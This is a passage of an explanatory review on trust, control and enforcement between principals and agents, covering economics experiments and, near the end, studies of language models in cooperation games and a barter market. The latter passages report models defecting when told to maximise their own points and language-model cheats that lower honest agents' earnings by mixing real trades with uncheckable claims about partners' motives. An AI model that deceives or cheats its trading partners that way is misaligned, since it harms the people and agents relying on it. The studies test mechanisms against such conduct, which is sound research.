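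People can also treat good conduct as an excuse to do less good later. In *High stakes*, an online experiment, people who had resisted the chance to cheat for a large sum later gave a smaller share of their earnings to charity, as if they had already done enough. Those who cheated as much as possible misjudged how immoral they would feel afterwards. If people underestimate their guilt, an ethical standard may deter them less than it should.

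### Wording and teaching a standard

A standard that leaves room for excuses will fail even among people who believe in it. A financial adviser who has sworn to "act with integrity" can recommend a fund that pays her a high commission and tell herself that it suits the client well enough. She would find it harder to excuse breaking a promise to tell each client what she earns from every product she recommends. The standard should also require her to find out what the fund charges, so that she can't use ignorance as an excuse. And it should hold her responsible for what an assistant or a program does on her instructions.

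The research on promises suggests that she should make this commitment to the client personally, in her own words if possible, and not only to her profession at a graduation ceremony. The wallet study suggests describing a breach plainly, because keeping a hidden commission may feel like a perk of the job until somebody calls it taking the client's money.

Teaching should take the same approach. Verschuere's laboratories tested something close to reciting general principles, and it did not work. Trainees would probably learn more by working through cases in which a respectable person has a plausible excuse, and saying what that person should have asked or refused to do. No study described here followed trainees long enough to show whether such lessons last.

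Organisations should also test an oath's wording before they rely on it. Zickfeld and colleagues asked experts and laypeople to predict which oaths would work best, and neither group identified the most effective ones, although the experts came closer.

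## Does control undermine trustworthiness or support it?

A client whose financial adviser has promised to disclose every commission might still install software that checks his emails. The software may stop him if he was planning to cheat her, but if he was planning to keep his word, he may feel insulted and do only what the software can check. Control can therefore both restrain bad agents and discourage good ones, and the principal needs to know which effect is larger.

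The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld measured both effects in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Each agent started with 120 points and each principal with none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters doubled whatever he gave. Before the agent decided, the principal could either leave the choice entirely to him or require him to give at least 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. Each pair played only once.

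A principal who faces selfish agents should always impose a minimum gift, because they will give exactly the minimum if they have to and nothing otherwise. But imposing a minimum also led many agents who would have freely given more to reduce their gifts, even though it should not have affected them. With a minimum of 5 points, about 50 per cent of agents gave only 5, compared with about 20 per cent who gave 5 or less when left free. The average gift fell from 25.1 points to 12.2. The principal received twice the gift, so one who imposed the minimum could expect about 24 points instead of 50.

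Falk and Kosfeld called this fall in voluntary giving the "hidden costs of control". Control can still benefit the principal overall, because a minimum also raises the gifts of agents who would have given less. In *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018) calculated the net effect from the original data.

| Minimum imposed | Average fall in the agent's gift | 95% confidence interval |
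|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 12.9 | 8.5 to 17.4 |
| 10 points | 5.5 | 2.8 to 8.2 |
| 20 points | 1.3 | −3.1 to 5.7 |

The loss shrank as the minimum rose, and at 20 points it was no longer statistically significant.

The result also depends on the share of agents who are selfish. Suppose half are selfish and give only what they must, while the rest would give 40 points if left free but only 25 if restricted. With a minimum of 5, the principal gains 5 points from each selfish agent but loses 15 from each of the others, so the average gift falls by 5. A minimum of 20 raises the average by 2.5. If three-quarters of the agents are selfish, even a minimum of 10 raises it, by 3.75. Two experimenters could therefore find the same resentment of control but reach different conclusions about whether control increases the average gift.

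### Do the hidden costs outweigh the benefits?

This is roughly what happened when other researchers repeated the experiment. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, ran the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 people from different student populations. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but found that these were usually too small to significantly undermine its benefits. According to Burdin and colleagues, between 41 and 45 per cent of the agents in these repetitions gave less when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, compared with 57 per cent in the original study.

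*Finding the Cost of Control* (Kessler and Leider, 2013) reviews other attempts with similar results. In one, Petra Hagemann found a drop of 5.3 points when the minimum was 10, almost the same as Falk and Kosfeld's, but with only 30 agents in each version she could not rule out chance. She also found that agents left free gave more when the instructions said the principal could "force" them to give points than when the instructions said "constrain". Hagemann concluded that agents in the original study may have been responding to what they thought the experimenters wanted.

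People may overstate how badly they would respond to control when they don't have to act on their answer, which matters to anyone who asks employees how they feel about being monitored. Falk and Kosfeld had also asked people in a questionnaire how motivated they would be in imaginary workplaces with and without control. In their repetitions, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues gave their own subjects the same questionnaire and got similar answers, even though those subjects had reacted less strongly to control in the game than Falk and Kosfeld's had. To find out why, they ran the game with another 228 people, who received a flat fee whatever they did. With no money at stake, the hidden costs of control significantly outweighed its benefits.

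### When does control backfire?

Kessler and Leider investigated when control leaves the principal worse off. They had 464 people play a similar game for 20 rounds with changing partners. The agent had 120 units, the principal received double what he gave, and the minimum was only 4 units. Before learning who would be the agent, the two players could agree that the agent would give 40 units, which would leave both with 80. Nobody could enforce this agreement, but it established what a decent agent would do. Between 2 and 12 per cent of agents gave 40 units without an agreement, depending on the version of the game, compared with between 31 and 47 per cent when the other player had asked for one.

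When players had no agreement, imposing the minimum never significantly harmed the principal, and in the basic version it helped her. Most agents gave 4 units or less anyway, so there was little goodwill to lose. If players had made an agreement, the effect depended on how they had introduced the minimum.

| How players introduced the minimum, after an agreement | Change in the agent's average gift |
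|---|---|
| The principal imposed it on the agent | −5.2 |
| One player imposed it on the other, in case the other became the agent | −9.1 |
| One player imposed it on whichever of them became the agent | −2.3 (not significant) |
| Both had to consent, and it applied to whichever became the agent | +2.4 |

In the first of these versions, the share of agents who gave 40 units fell from 56 to 41 per cent when the principal imposed the minimum. The resentment disappeared, or became too weak to detect, when the person imposing the rule might also have to follow it.

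When Kessler and Leider raised the minimum from 4 to 10 units, some agents still responded by giving less, but the average gift fell only from 29.5 to 28.2 units, which was not significant. Agents who seldom imposed a minimum when they were principals themselves gave about 4.5 units less when restricted, while those who often imposed one hardly reacted. Control therefore made the principal worse off only if agents already followed a norm of generosity, she imposed the control on them alone, the control was weak, and the agents seldom used control themselves.

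The evidence for the individual conditions is uneven. In the simplest statistical tests, the loss of 5.2 units in the basic version was only borderline significant, although a regression that compared each person with themselves gave a clearer result. Consent probably makes control much less offensive, but the experiment is weaker evidence that it makes people more generous. When neither player asked for a minimum, agents gave about 27 units, more than the 22 they gave on average when the other player asked for one. Agents gave least when they had offered to accept a minimum and their partner had refused. They may have taken the refusal as a sign that their partner had been planning to give little.

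The conditions help to explain the conflicting results. Kessler and Leider also ran a version without the chance to make an agreement, which was closer to Falk and Kosfeld's design. Agents left free in this version gave 16.4 units on average and controlled agents gave 14.9, a difference that was not significant. In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, agents left free gave 25.1. Those subjects seem to have arrived with a stronger norm of generosity, so control could do more damage to it.

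### What makes control legitimate?

*Legitimacy of Control* (Schnedler and Vadovic, 2007) proposed that people are more likely to accept control if it isn't aimed at them in particular, or if it protects something that belongs to the person imposing it. For example, most people don't resent a locked till in a shop, but a cashier might resent a manager who searches only her bag.

Schnedler and Vadovic's model is based on guilt, which is also one explanation of why promises work. An agent who hates to disappoint people gives as much as he thinks the principal expects. If she imposes a minimum of 10 and he infers that she expects only 10, he can give 10 without feeling guilty, even if he would otherwise have given 30. If he regards the minimum as legitimate, he doesn't conclude that she expects less of him, so he still gives 30. In the model, control has hidden costs exactly when the agent considers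 it illegitimate. This follows almost directly from how they define legitimacy, so the claim to test is their explanation of what makes people see control as legitimate.

They tested it with three versions of Falk and Kosfeld's game. The first repeated the original game with a minimum of 10. In the second, a computer program had an even chance of replacing the agent and giving as little as the rules allowed. The principal decided on the minimum without knowing which she faced, so an agent had less reason to take it personally. In the third, the principal started with 20 points and the agent with 110, and the agent could take the principal's points as well as give her some of his own. The minimum prevented him from taking any. The possible payoffs were the same as in the first version, but the minimum looked like protection against theft.

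| Version | Agents who gave less when controlled | Average hidden cost, in points | Principals who used control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the agent | 37% | 6.9 | 23 of 33 |
| Might apply to a computer | 9% | 2.1 | 32 of 33 |
| Protected the principal's points | 11% | none | 32 of 36 |

In the first version, the minimum gained the principal 8.3 points on average from agents who would have given less, against a hidden cost of 6.9. She was slightly better off with control, though not significantly so. In the other two versions the hidden cost was significantly lower. (The average for the third version depends heavily on one agent who gave everything when controlled and nothing when free, but the difference remains significant without that person.)

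Legitimacy may not be the whole explanation. Schnedler and Vadovic suggest that expectations could also matter. Every agent in the version with the computer expected the principal to impose the minimum, so they could learn little about her opinion of them when she did. If so, control would do less damage when it is routine, even if nobody has given a good reason for it. But in the first version, 28 of the 32 agents who answered also expected control, and over a third of agents still gave less.

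On this evidence, an employer who wants to check expense claims would be wise to check everyone's, including her own, and to explain what the checks protect. If she checks only an employee she suspects, she signals to that employee that she expects dishonesty.

### Do agents punish control or reward restraint?

An agent who gives 30 points when free and 10 when restricted might be punishing the principal for her distrust. Or he might normally give 10, and give 30 to thank her for trusting him. Or he might dislike any loss of freedom, no matter who is responsible.

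Burdin and colleagues separated these explanations by having a third person, who was paid a fixed fee, decide in some groups whether to impose the minimum of 10. Agents in those groups had no reason to thank or punish the principal for the decision, because the principal hadn't made it.

| Average gift, in points | Minimum imposed | Agent left free |
|---|---|---|
| Principal decided | 17.5 | 21.2 |
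| Third person decided | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Agents who were left free gave 8 points more when the principal had chosen to trust them than when a third person had made the decision, which suggests that they were rewarding her restraint. Of the agents whose principal decided, 42 per cent gave more when left free, compared with only 4 per cent of those for whom a third person decided. The results don't fit the idea that agents punished control, because they gave almost the same whether the principal or the third person imposed the minimum. Nor do they suggest that agents simply valued their freedom, because agents gave less when the third person left them free than when that person imposed the minimum.

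The groups were small, with 38 and 53 agents, and the difference between the free agents was only just significant. But the result fits the earlier trust game, in which principals who could have threatened a fine but chose not to got the most back. An agent can only reward restraint if he knows the principal could have controlled him. Burdin and colleagues therefore suggest that principals may do better to keep the power to control and not use it than to hand it to a neutral outsider. In their experiment, however, principals who held back did only about as well as those who imposed the minimum, because 37 per cent of agents used their freedom to give less.

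### Does trust matter more when enforcement is strong?

All these experiments concern a single meeting, in which control limits what the agent can do. In a longer relationship, the principal can also learn which agents are reliable, and the rules affect how much she can learn. Trust and enforcement may be substitutes, in which case trust matters most where the rules are weak, because it has to make up for what nobody can enforce. They may instead be complements, meaning that each works better with more of the other.

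Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, tested this in laboratory markets with seven principals and ten agents. Each market lasted fifteen rounds. A principal offered a wage and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 9, and the agent could then choose any level. More effort made a high return for the principal more likely, but the agent bore the cost. Together they gained 14 points from trading at the lowest effort and 71 at the highest.

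The researchers varied the principals' initial trust by showing them real results from an earlier gift-exchange experiment. Some saw a market in which agents had repaid higher wages with much more effort, and others saw one in which agents had hardly responded. Principals who saw the first market expected significantly more effort. The agents did not know that principals had received this information, so it could affect the market only through the principals' beliefs. The researchers tested each kind of belief under three levels of enforcement.

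| Enforcement | Rules | Effect of higher initial trust on gains from trade |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Principals can break their wage promises, and nobody can recognise a former partner | None |
| Medium | Principals must pay the wage they promised | Positive at first, then fades |
| Strong | Principals must pay, and can also recognise agents they have hired before | Large and lasting, except near the end |

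With weak enforcement, principals promised high wages and seldom paid them. Even trusting principals kept their promise in only 13 per cent of deals, and the others in 11 per cent. By the end, principals were promising more than 40 or 50 points on average and paying less than 10. Agents soon stopped believing them. Trust made no difference to effort, which averaged 2.6 in the markets with trusting principals and 2.5 in the others.

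Medium enforcement solved this problem, because agents could count on a generous wage. Some agents repaid it with more effort, but others took the money and did the minimum. Trusting principals paid more at first and got more effort, but on average the extra effort was worth less to them than the extra pay. As they discovered this, they gradually lowered the wages they offered towards those of the distrustful principals.

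With strong enforcement, a principal could reserve high wages for agents who had served her well before. A simplified example with the experiment's payoffs shows why this made trust last. Suppose some agents repay a wage of 40 with an effort of 7, and the rest always choose the lowest effort. A principal who pays 40 earns 33 on average from the first kind and loses 21 on the second. If she pays 10, everyone chooses the lowest effort and she earns 9.

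If 40 per cent of agents are of the first kind, paying 40 to a stranger earns her only 0.6 on average, so she does better to pay 10. If she can recognise agents, however, paying 40 once is also a way to find a good one. It costs her 8.4 compared with the low wage, but it gives her a 40 per cent chance of finding someone who will earn her 24 more in every later round. The attempt has paid for itself by the next round. (This assumes that one round is enough to tell the two kinds apart. In the experiment, principals saw only a return that depended partly on luck.)

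If she wrongly believes that only 5 per cent of agents are of the first kind, she expects to lose 27.3 by trying the high wage and to gain only 16.8 from it over the remaining fourteen rounds. She therefore pays everyone 10, gets the lowest effort and never discovers her mistake. Her distrust appears justified, even though 40 per cent of the agents would have repaid a high wage.

Strong enforcement makes two stable outcomes possible, one in which principals search for good agents and reward them, and another in which principals pay all agents little. Initial trust affects which outcome a market settles into, which economists call equilibrium selection. Under weak enforcement only the poor outcome is stable, so initial trust cannot change where the market settles. Accordingly, better enforcement brought large gains to trusting principals and little or nothing to distrustful ones. Bartling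 and colleagues conclude that a government may achieve little if it improves its courts without raising trust, or campaigns for trust without improving its courts.

The result is weaker evidence about controlling agents than the word "enforcement" suggests, because the rules never obliged agents to work harder. They made principals keep their promises and let them remember whom they had dealt with, which makes a continuing relationship possible. The experiment is good evidence that trust depends on conditions like these, but it did not test whether trust survives when a principal restricts or penalises her agents.

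Enforcement can also become strong enough to replace trust. In a fourth version, every principal could see the results of all the agents in the market, including other principals' agents. Even principals with low initial trust then did well, presumably because they could learn from other people's experience instead of risking their own money. A contract that covered everything and that a court could always enforce would leave no role for trust. Trust therefore seems to matter most when enforcement is partial, so that the rules let a principal find and reward a good agent but do not guarantee her one.

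### How inspections and trust affect each other

A principal who deals with the same agent for years can also decide from time to time whether to check on it. *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) analyses this decision with a mathematical model. One example is a donor that sends money to a foreign government and wants it to keep corruption low.

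In the model, the agent's quality is either high or low, and can change at any time. Effort makes high quality more likely, but quality also persists, so neglect doesn't lower it immediately. The principal can't see effort or quality. She decides continuously whether to approve the agent, for instance by paying out aid, and gains from doing so only if quality is high. To learn the truth, she has to pay for an inspection. She can't fine the agent or commit in advance to a schedule of inspections. The agent cares only about getting approval and avoiding effort, so the model leaves out hurt feelings.

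Trust here means the probability the principal assigns to the agent's quality being high. Suppose that, relative to her safe payoff, she gains 10 when she approves a good agent and loses 10 when she approves a bad one, as in the entrusting game. She should then approve whenever her trust is above 50 per cent. If a shock hits quality once every two years on average and the agent makes no effort, her trust falls from 100 per cent just after a successful inspection to 78 per cent six months later and 61 per cent after a year.

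An inspection is worth paying for only if it might change her decision. This creates three regions.

- When trust is high, she is almost sure that quality is good, so she approves without checking. Achim and Knoepfle call this blind trust.
- When trust is in the middle, she could easily be wrong, so she inspects.
- When trust is low, she is almost sure that quality is bad, so she neither approves nor inspects. This is blind distrust.

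A relationship can move through these regions in a cycle. After passing an inspection, the agent knows the next one is some way off, so it makes no effort and trust gradually declines. When trust reaches the middle region, the principal starts to inspect at random, and the agent makes some effort in case she does. If the agent passes an inspection, the period of blind trust begins again. If it fails, she withdraws approval and her trust falls to zero. The agent then works as hard as it can to recover, and after a fixed time she inspects again. Passing restores her full trust, and failing sends the agent back to the start of its recovery.

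While the inspector trusts the agent, her inspections have to be random because their interests conflict. If she were certain to inspect, the agent would work hard, and she would have no reason to inspect. If she were certain not to, the agent would not work, and she would want to check. Under distrust, their incentives align. She gains from inspecting if the agent has been working, and the agent gains from working if she is going to inspect. But if the agent expects her never to come back, it stops working, and she is right not to return. The relationship can therefore end for good after one failed inspection, even when both sides would have gained from a recovery.

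Communication can prevent some of these breakdowns. If the agent can report that quality has improved, the principal can inspect at once instead of waiting, which leaves her better off than without reports. The agent will sometimes claim an improvement that hasn't happened, but an immediate inspection exposes the false claim. Reports are useless while the principal trusts the agent, because the agent would then always report whatever avoided an inspection.

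The most surprising result is that cheaper inspections can destroy the agent's reason to work. When an inspection costs less, the principal inspects sooner, which shortens the periods of blind trust. Those periods are the agent's reward for passing. Suppose approval is worth 1 a month to the agent, and the effort it needs to pass the next inspection costs it 10. If passing brings twelve months of approval before it has to make that effort again, the effort is worthwhile. If cheaper inspections cut this to nine months, the agent does better to make no effort, enjoy the approval it has and let the relationship end. (The example leaves out discounting and treats the timing of inspections as fixed.)

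This problem differs from the resentment that Falk and Kosfeld found, because it arises even with a completely selfish agent. A larger reward for passing would help, and so would a binding promise to leave a successful agent alone for a while, but an apology or an explanation would not. The principal in the model can't make such a promise, although real authorities sometimes do something like it. Achim and Knoepfle mention that the American workplace safety regulator leaves at least two years between inspections. They also point to Pakistan and Kenya, where donors froze foreign aid as corruption rose and resumed it after reforms. The aid cases resemble the model's cycles, but nobody has tested whether the model's reasons explain them. The model also doesn't imply that costly inspections are generally better, since if they are too expensive, the principal never inspects and the agent never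 works.

### When is control the better choice?

Control is most clearly worthwhile when agents are selfish, because they have no goodwill to lose. In Kessler and Leider's experiment, agents who had made no agreement with the principal gave 5.6 units on average when no minimum was set. A minimum of 10 raised the average to 13.3. A principal seldom knows her agents' motives, but she may know how similar agents behave without restrictions. If most of them do very little, she risks little by imposing a minimum.

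She should also prefer control when she can enforce most of what she needs. A warehouse owner who wants every pallet counted can require a count and check it, and she loses little if the staff then do no more than that. Control is most likely to do more harm than good when it is weak and covers only a small part of a job. A hospital can require a nurse to arrive on time, but it can't write a rule for noticing that a patient looks worse than yesterday. If strict timekeeping made the nurse less attentive, the hospital would have enforced the less important part of the job and weakened the rest.

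The third case is harm that nobody can undo. Most of the experiments compare averages, which can obscure the bad outcomes that matter most to a principal who couldn't recover from one. In Burdin and colleagues' experiment, agents whom the principal left free gave slightly more on average than those she restricted. But at least a quarter of the free agents gave nothing, while the restricted agents had to give at least 10. A principal who depends on a single agent may prefer that guaranteed minimum to a slightly higher average.

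Suppose the principal in the entrusting game loses 1,000 when an agent betrays her, instead of getting nothing, and that 99 agents in a hundred are honest. Trusting an agent without control is then worth 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 9.8, which is less than the 10 she keeps by trusting nobody. Now suppose control makes betrayal impossible, but every agent resents it and serves her less well, so she gets 15 instead of 20. She should still impose control, because 15 is more than she can expect without it, even though 99 in a hundred of the agents it offends are honest.

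Learning from experience also does little to prevent such harm. The principals in Bartling and colleagues' markets found good agents by paying some bad ones first, and the donor in the inspection model lets trust decline before she checks. Both can withstand being wrong for a while, but a client who has entrusted her life savings to one adviser can't. She could require a second signature on any withdrawal above a certain sum, and ask the firm to apply the same rule to every client and adviser. A good adviser has little reason to resent this rule, because it protects her own property and singles nobody out. She can still leave the choice of investments to him.

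## What happens when the mechanisms are tested side by side?

A client who wants more protection than a second signature could also check her adviser's reputation, ask him to post a bond, or look for an adviser who shares her goals. The next table shows what each mechanism needs in the entrusting game if principals notice every betrayal, and its results on the three tests. The last column shows what each mechanism would need if betrayal paid 100 instead of 30, which raises the temptation from 10 to 80.

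| Mechanism | What it needs | Conduct nobody sees | Known last round | Temptation of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing relationship | Discount factor of at least 1/2 | Fails | Fails | Discount factor of at least 8/9 |
| Shared record | Discount factor of at least 1/2, and every principal sees the record | Fails | Fails, unless the agent can sell its name | Discount factor of at least 8/9 |
| Distrust of newcomers, where names are free | Two rounds of distrust, at a discount factor of 0.9 | Fails | Fails | 21 rounds of distrust |
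| Bond | At least 10 | Fails | Works if the holder returns it afterwards | At least 80 |
| Wish to repay trust | At least half of agents have it | Mostly works | Works | Little evidence |
| Shared goal | Weight of at least 1/2 on the principal's payoff | Works | Works | Weight of at least 4 |
| Ethical standard | Moral cost of at least 10 | Works | Works | Moral cost of at least 80 |

A principal can choose the size of a bond, but she has little influence over the strength of an agent's conscience.

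These conditions don't show how well the mechanisms work in practice. In theory, for instance, a continuing relationship and a shared record should keep agents equally honest, because both need the same discount factor. To find out whether they do, researchers have to test both in one experiment, with the same payoffs and similar people.

### Strangers, records and lasting partners

Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004), in *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, tested mechanisms side by side with 144 American students, who traded for 30 rounds and took turns as buyer and seller. In each round the buyer could keep 35 cents or pay it to the seller. If the seller then shipped the goods, each ended the round with 50 cents. If the seller kept the money and shipped nothing, the seller ended with 70 cents and the buyer with none. A buyer therefore needed at least a 70 per cent chance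 of delivery to avoid losing money on average, compared with 50 per cent in the entrusting game.

| Market (48 students in each) | How often buyers bought | How often they bought from a seller with no record |
|---|---|---|
| New partner each round, no information | 37% | 65% |
| New partner each round, seller's full record shown | 56% | 77% |
| Same partner throughout | 83% | 93% |

Sellers' records nearly tripled the number of completed trades, but the market with lasting partners completed 1.8 times as many trades as the market with records. Standard theory predicts no difference between these two markets, because buyers knew just as much about their sellers in both.

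Bolton and colleagues explain the gap by who benefits from trust. A buyer who tries an untested seller learns whether he is honest. With a lasting partner, she can use that knowledge in later rounds, but among strangers it helps only the seller's next buyers. With lasting partners, buying from an untested seller earned 40 cents on average, more than the 35 cents a buyer could keep by refusing. In the market with records, where buyers dealt with strangers, it earned 31 cents, so they did better to let others test new sellers.

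Honest sellers also lost sales when other sellers cheated. In the market with records, a seller who had shipped his last order made a sale about 67 per cent of the time if the buyer's own last purchase had arrived, but only 58 per cent of the time if another seller had cheated her. Lasting partners may have had a further advantage because they swapped roles, so a cheated buyer could keep the other person's money when her turn came to sell.

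Trade collapsed in the last two rounds both with records and with lasting partners, as the table of conditions would suggest, although a few sellers still shipped. The experiment probably overstates how well real rating systems work, because the computer recorded every decision accurately and nobody had to leave a rating.

### Choosing between agents

A buyer in these markets who distrusted her seller could only sit out the round and lose a chance to trade. If she could have bought from a rival with a better record, she would have kept that chance, and the seller she distrusted would still have lost the sale.

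*Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) compared the effects of reputation and competition in a trust game. When agents were anonymous, principals did not trust them and agents were not trustworthy. Efficiency quadrupled once principals could identify agents, but reached only a third of the maximum. Showing principals every agent's complete history made no further difference. When agents competed, the trust problem almost disappeared, even though principals had only minimal information about them.

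Bolton, Loebecke and Ockenfels likewise found in *Does Competition Promote Trust and Trustworthiness in Online Trading?* that competition improved trust and trustworthiness among strangers who relied on other people's feedback. But Huck, Lünser and Tyran found in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* that price competition lowered efficiency because buyers paid too little attention to sellers' reputations. Careful buyers would treat a price close to cost as a warning, but these buyers apparently did not. Competition seems to help more when principals choose agents by their conduct than when a low price distracts them.

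### Six language models and four games

Language models make it easier to compare many mechanisms, because the same program can read the rules of any game and play it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games and told each model to maximise its own points. The first two games were the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player common project. The third was a traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers set prices and each gains by slightly undercutting the other. The fourth was a trust game similar to the entrusting game. Both players got 10 points if the principal entrusted her money and the agent shared the returns. If the agent kept the returns, he got 20 and the principal got nothing.

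In single rounds without any mechanism, the newer models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, an older model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

The researchers then added one mechanism at a time. In the repetition condition, the same players stayed together and had an 80 per cent chance of playing another round. In the reputation condition, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's recent record. In one version, they also saw how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.

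A mediator is a neutral third party that publishes its plan in advance and makes decisions for any player who delegates to it. In the entrusting game, it could hand over the principal's property only if the agent had also delegated, and then honour her trust on the agent's behalf. An agent that delegates gets 20 and one that refuses gets 10, so even a selfish agent delegates. This works in a single round, however large the temptation, as long as the principal never trusts an agent that refuses. But a mediator can guarantee only actions it can carry out itself.

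Under the last mechanism, players could sign a contract to pay each other depending on what they did. Suppose the agent agrees to pay the principal 11 if it betrays her. Betrayal then earns it 19, less than the 20 it gets for honouring her trust. The principal is also safe, because even a betrayal leaves her with 11, more than the 10 she would have if she had trusted nobody. With a contract, unlike a bond, the agent keeps the money until it cheats, so payment has to be enforced.

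The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on which to use. In the next table, 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated.

| Mechanism | Average over four games | Trust game only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.89 |
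| Mediation | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Tewolde and colleagues proved that all these mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium if players are patient enough and records are detailed enough, although universal defection remains an equilibrium.

Contracts did best overall, but repetition did best in the trust game, which most resembles the problem a principal faces. Most of the models had trouble writing a contract for that game, and only half to two-thirds of their proposals made cooperation an equilibrium.

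Much of the difference between contracts, mediation and repetition also comes from weaker models. GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B, for example, often failed to delegate to a mediator when doing so would have earned them more. When the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common, scores rose to 0.99 or higher under all three mechanisms. Without any mechanism, cooperation almost disappeared.

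Reputation worked less well than expected, even though it gave the models much the same kind of information as repetition. The models cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record, which gives an agent little reason to build a good record. Adding information about partners' earlier partners made the results worse, although in theory it should help players tell justified defections from unjustified ones.

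Tewolde and colleagues contrast this result with a human experiment in which, they say, people tended to give more under indirect than direct reciprocity. For that experiment, reported in *An experimental test of direct and indirect reciprocity*, Dufwenberg, Gneezy and colleagues (2000) adapted the investment game to compare people who repaid their benefactor with people who could only reward somebody else. They also varied whether recipients knew how much the experimenters had multiplied the gift.

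Rewarding somebody else passes kindness on but has little to do with reputation, because the recipient doesn't need a good record. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people respond to reputation better than language models do. The markets run by Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels are a closer comparison, and people in them also cooperated more with lasting partners than with strangers whose records they could see.

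Later evidence on passing kindness on is mixed. Herne, Lappalainen and Kestilä-Kekkonen (2013), in *Experimental comparison of direct, general, and indirect reciprocity*, found that it was as strong as direct repayment, but Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016), in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*, found that it did not last.

### A market with cheats in it

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, July 2026) tested mechanisms in a more complicated setting. Eighteen agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods but could benefit only from consuming the other two. They had to barter with their neighbours, and an agent could take a partner's goods without delivering its own. The agents could always send each other messages. Over 200 rounds, the researchers added 16 programs that cheated whenever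 they could.

| Mechanism | How it worked | Average earnings of honest agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program carried out trades for agents that delegated | 1,556 |
| Choice of partners | Agents saw reputation scores and could drop or add partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator | A program fined and suspended offenders | 1,288 |
| Messages only | No formal mechanism | 1,209 |
| Contracts | Two agents could agree on a penalty of 6 for non-delivery | 1,130 |
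| Reputation | Everyone saw every agent's score | 1,105 |
| Complaints | Victims could pay 1 to bring a case | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent could pay 1 to take 3 from another | 685 |

Mediation again did well, but contracts, the best mechanism in *CoopEval*, did slightly worse than messages alone. The *CoopEval* players voted on one contract and played under it, whereas these agents had to negotiate a new contract for each deal. They rejected or ignored nearly a third of the contracts and breached about a fifth of those that came due. They completed 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 when they could only send messages.

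Reputation scores alone did not help either, but agents earned much more when they could also choose their partners. This fits Huck, Lünser and Tyran's finding that people benefited more from competition than from extra information. Agents did worst with private punishment, even though the same terms had raised contributions among Fehr and Gächter's students. Ng and Shen think agents left the punishing to others.

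They then tried to break mediation by using language models as cheats. The strongest attack lowered honest agents' earnings by 13 per cent. The attackers cited real trades and added uncheckable claims about a partner's motives, such as that he was saving his best offers for someone else. Honest agents traded less among themselves, but those who still trusted each other could use the mediator safely.

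Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. One version of the attack raised honest agents' earnings by 14 per cent. Ng and Shen suggest that its clumsy attackers gave honest agents more partners to trade with, but if the increase was due to chance, the 7 per cent gap between contracts and messages alone could easily be due to chance too. Mediation's 29 per cent lead over messages alone is more convincing, especially since *CoopEval* also found that mediation worked well.

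### Is an agent under control if it agreed to be bound?

An agent that has delegated its decision to a mediator can't betray the principal, and an agent that has signed a contract has to pay a penalty if it does. Both mechanisms are therefore control by the definition used earlier, which covers restrictions and penalties.

However, the agent has agreed to the mediator or contract, as it would to a bond. In *CoopEval*, players could always act as in the original game, and no contract took effect until every player had accepted it. But an agent that changes its mind halfway through a deal is as restricted as one that never consented. The principal also needs an enforcer that both sides trust, just as she would if she had imposed the rule herself. In both studies, software did the enforcing without mistakes and free of charge.

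"Control by consent" therefore seems the most accurate name for these devices. Their success is better evidence for letting people choose their own controls than for doing without control. Consent still has practical advantages. Kessler and Leider's experiment suggests that people resent a restriction less when they have agreed to it. Refusal can also be informative. An honest agent loses nothing by delegating to a free mediator, so a principal has reason to be wary of an agent that insists on keeping the option to cheat.

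Mediators and contracts suited these games unusually well because players had only a few possible moves and knew all the rules and payoffs. A mediator could make any move for a player, and a contract could attach a payment to it. Neither would do much to make a nurse attentive, because attentiveness is not a single move that can be delegated or tied to a payment in this way.

### From programs to people

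The evidence for mediators and contracts in these studies comes entirely from programs, and people may respond differently. A person might take offence at a request to use a mediator, for example. In both studies, the researchers told the models to pursue only their own earnings, so the studies tested incentives but not gratitude, shared goals or ethical standards.

Results for people dealing with each other may not apply to people dealing with programs. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, participants gave more when an observer could later reward them, even with programs in the network. But their odds of helping a program were only about a sixth of their odds of helping another person.

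The experiments also provide little evidence about large temptations. Sellers in the student markets could gain 20 cents by cheating, and the language models played for points.

Even among programs, results for one model may not hold for later ones, and the newest models in *CoopEval* date from 2025. In most single-round games, GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, while GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, almost never did. A principal who tested GPT-4o and then switched to GPT-5.2 could no longer have relied on the cooperation seen in the test.
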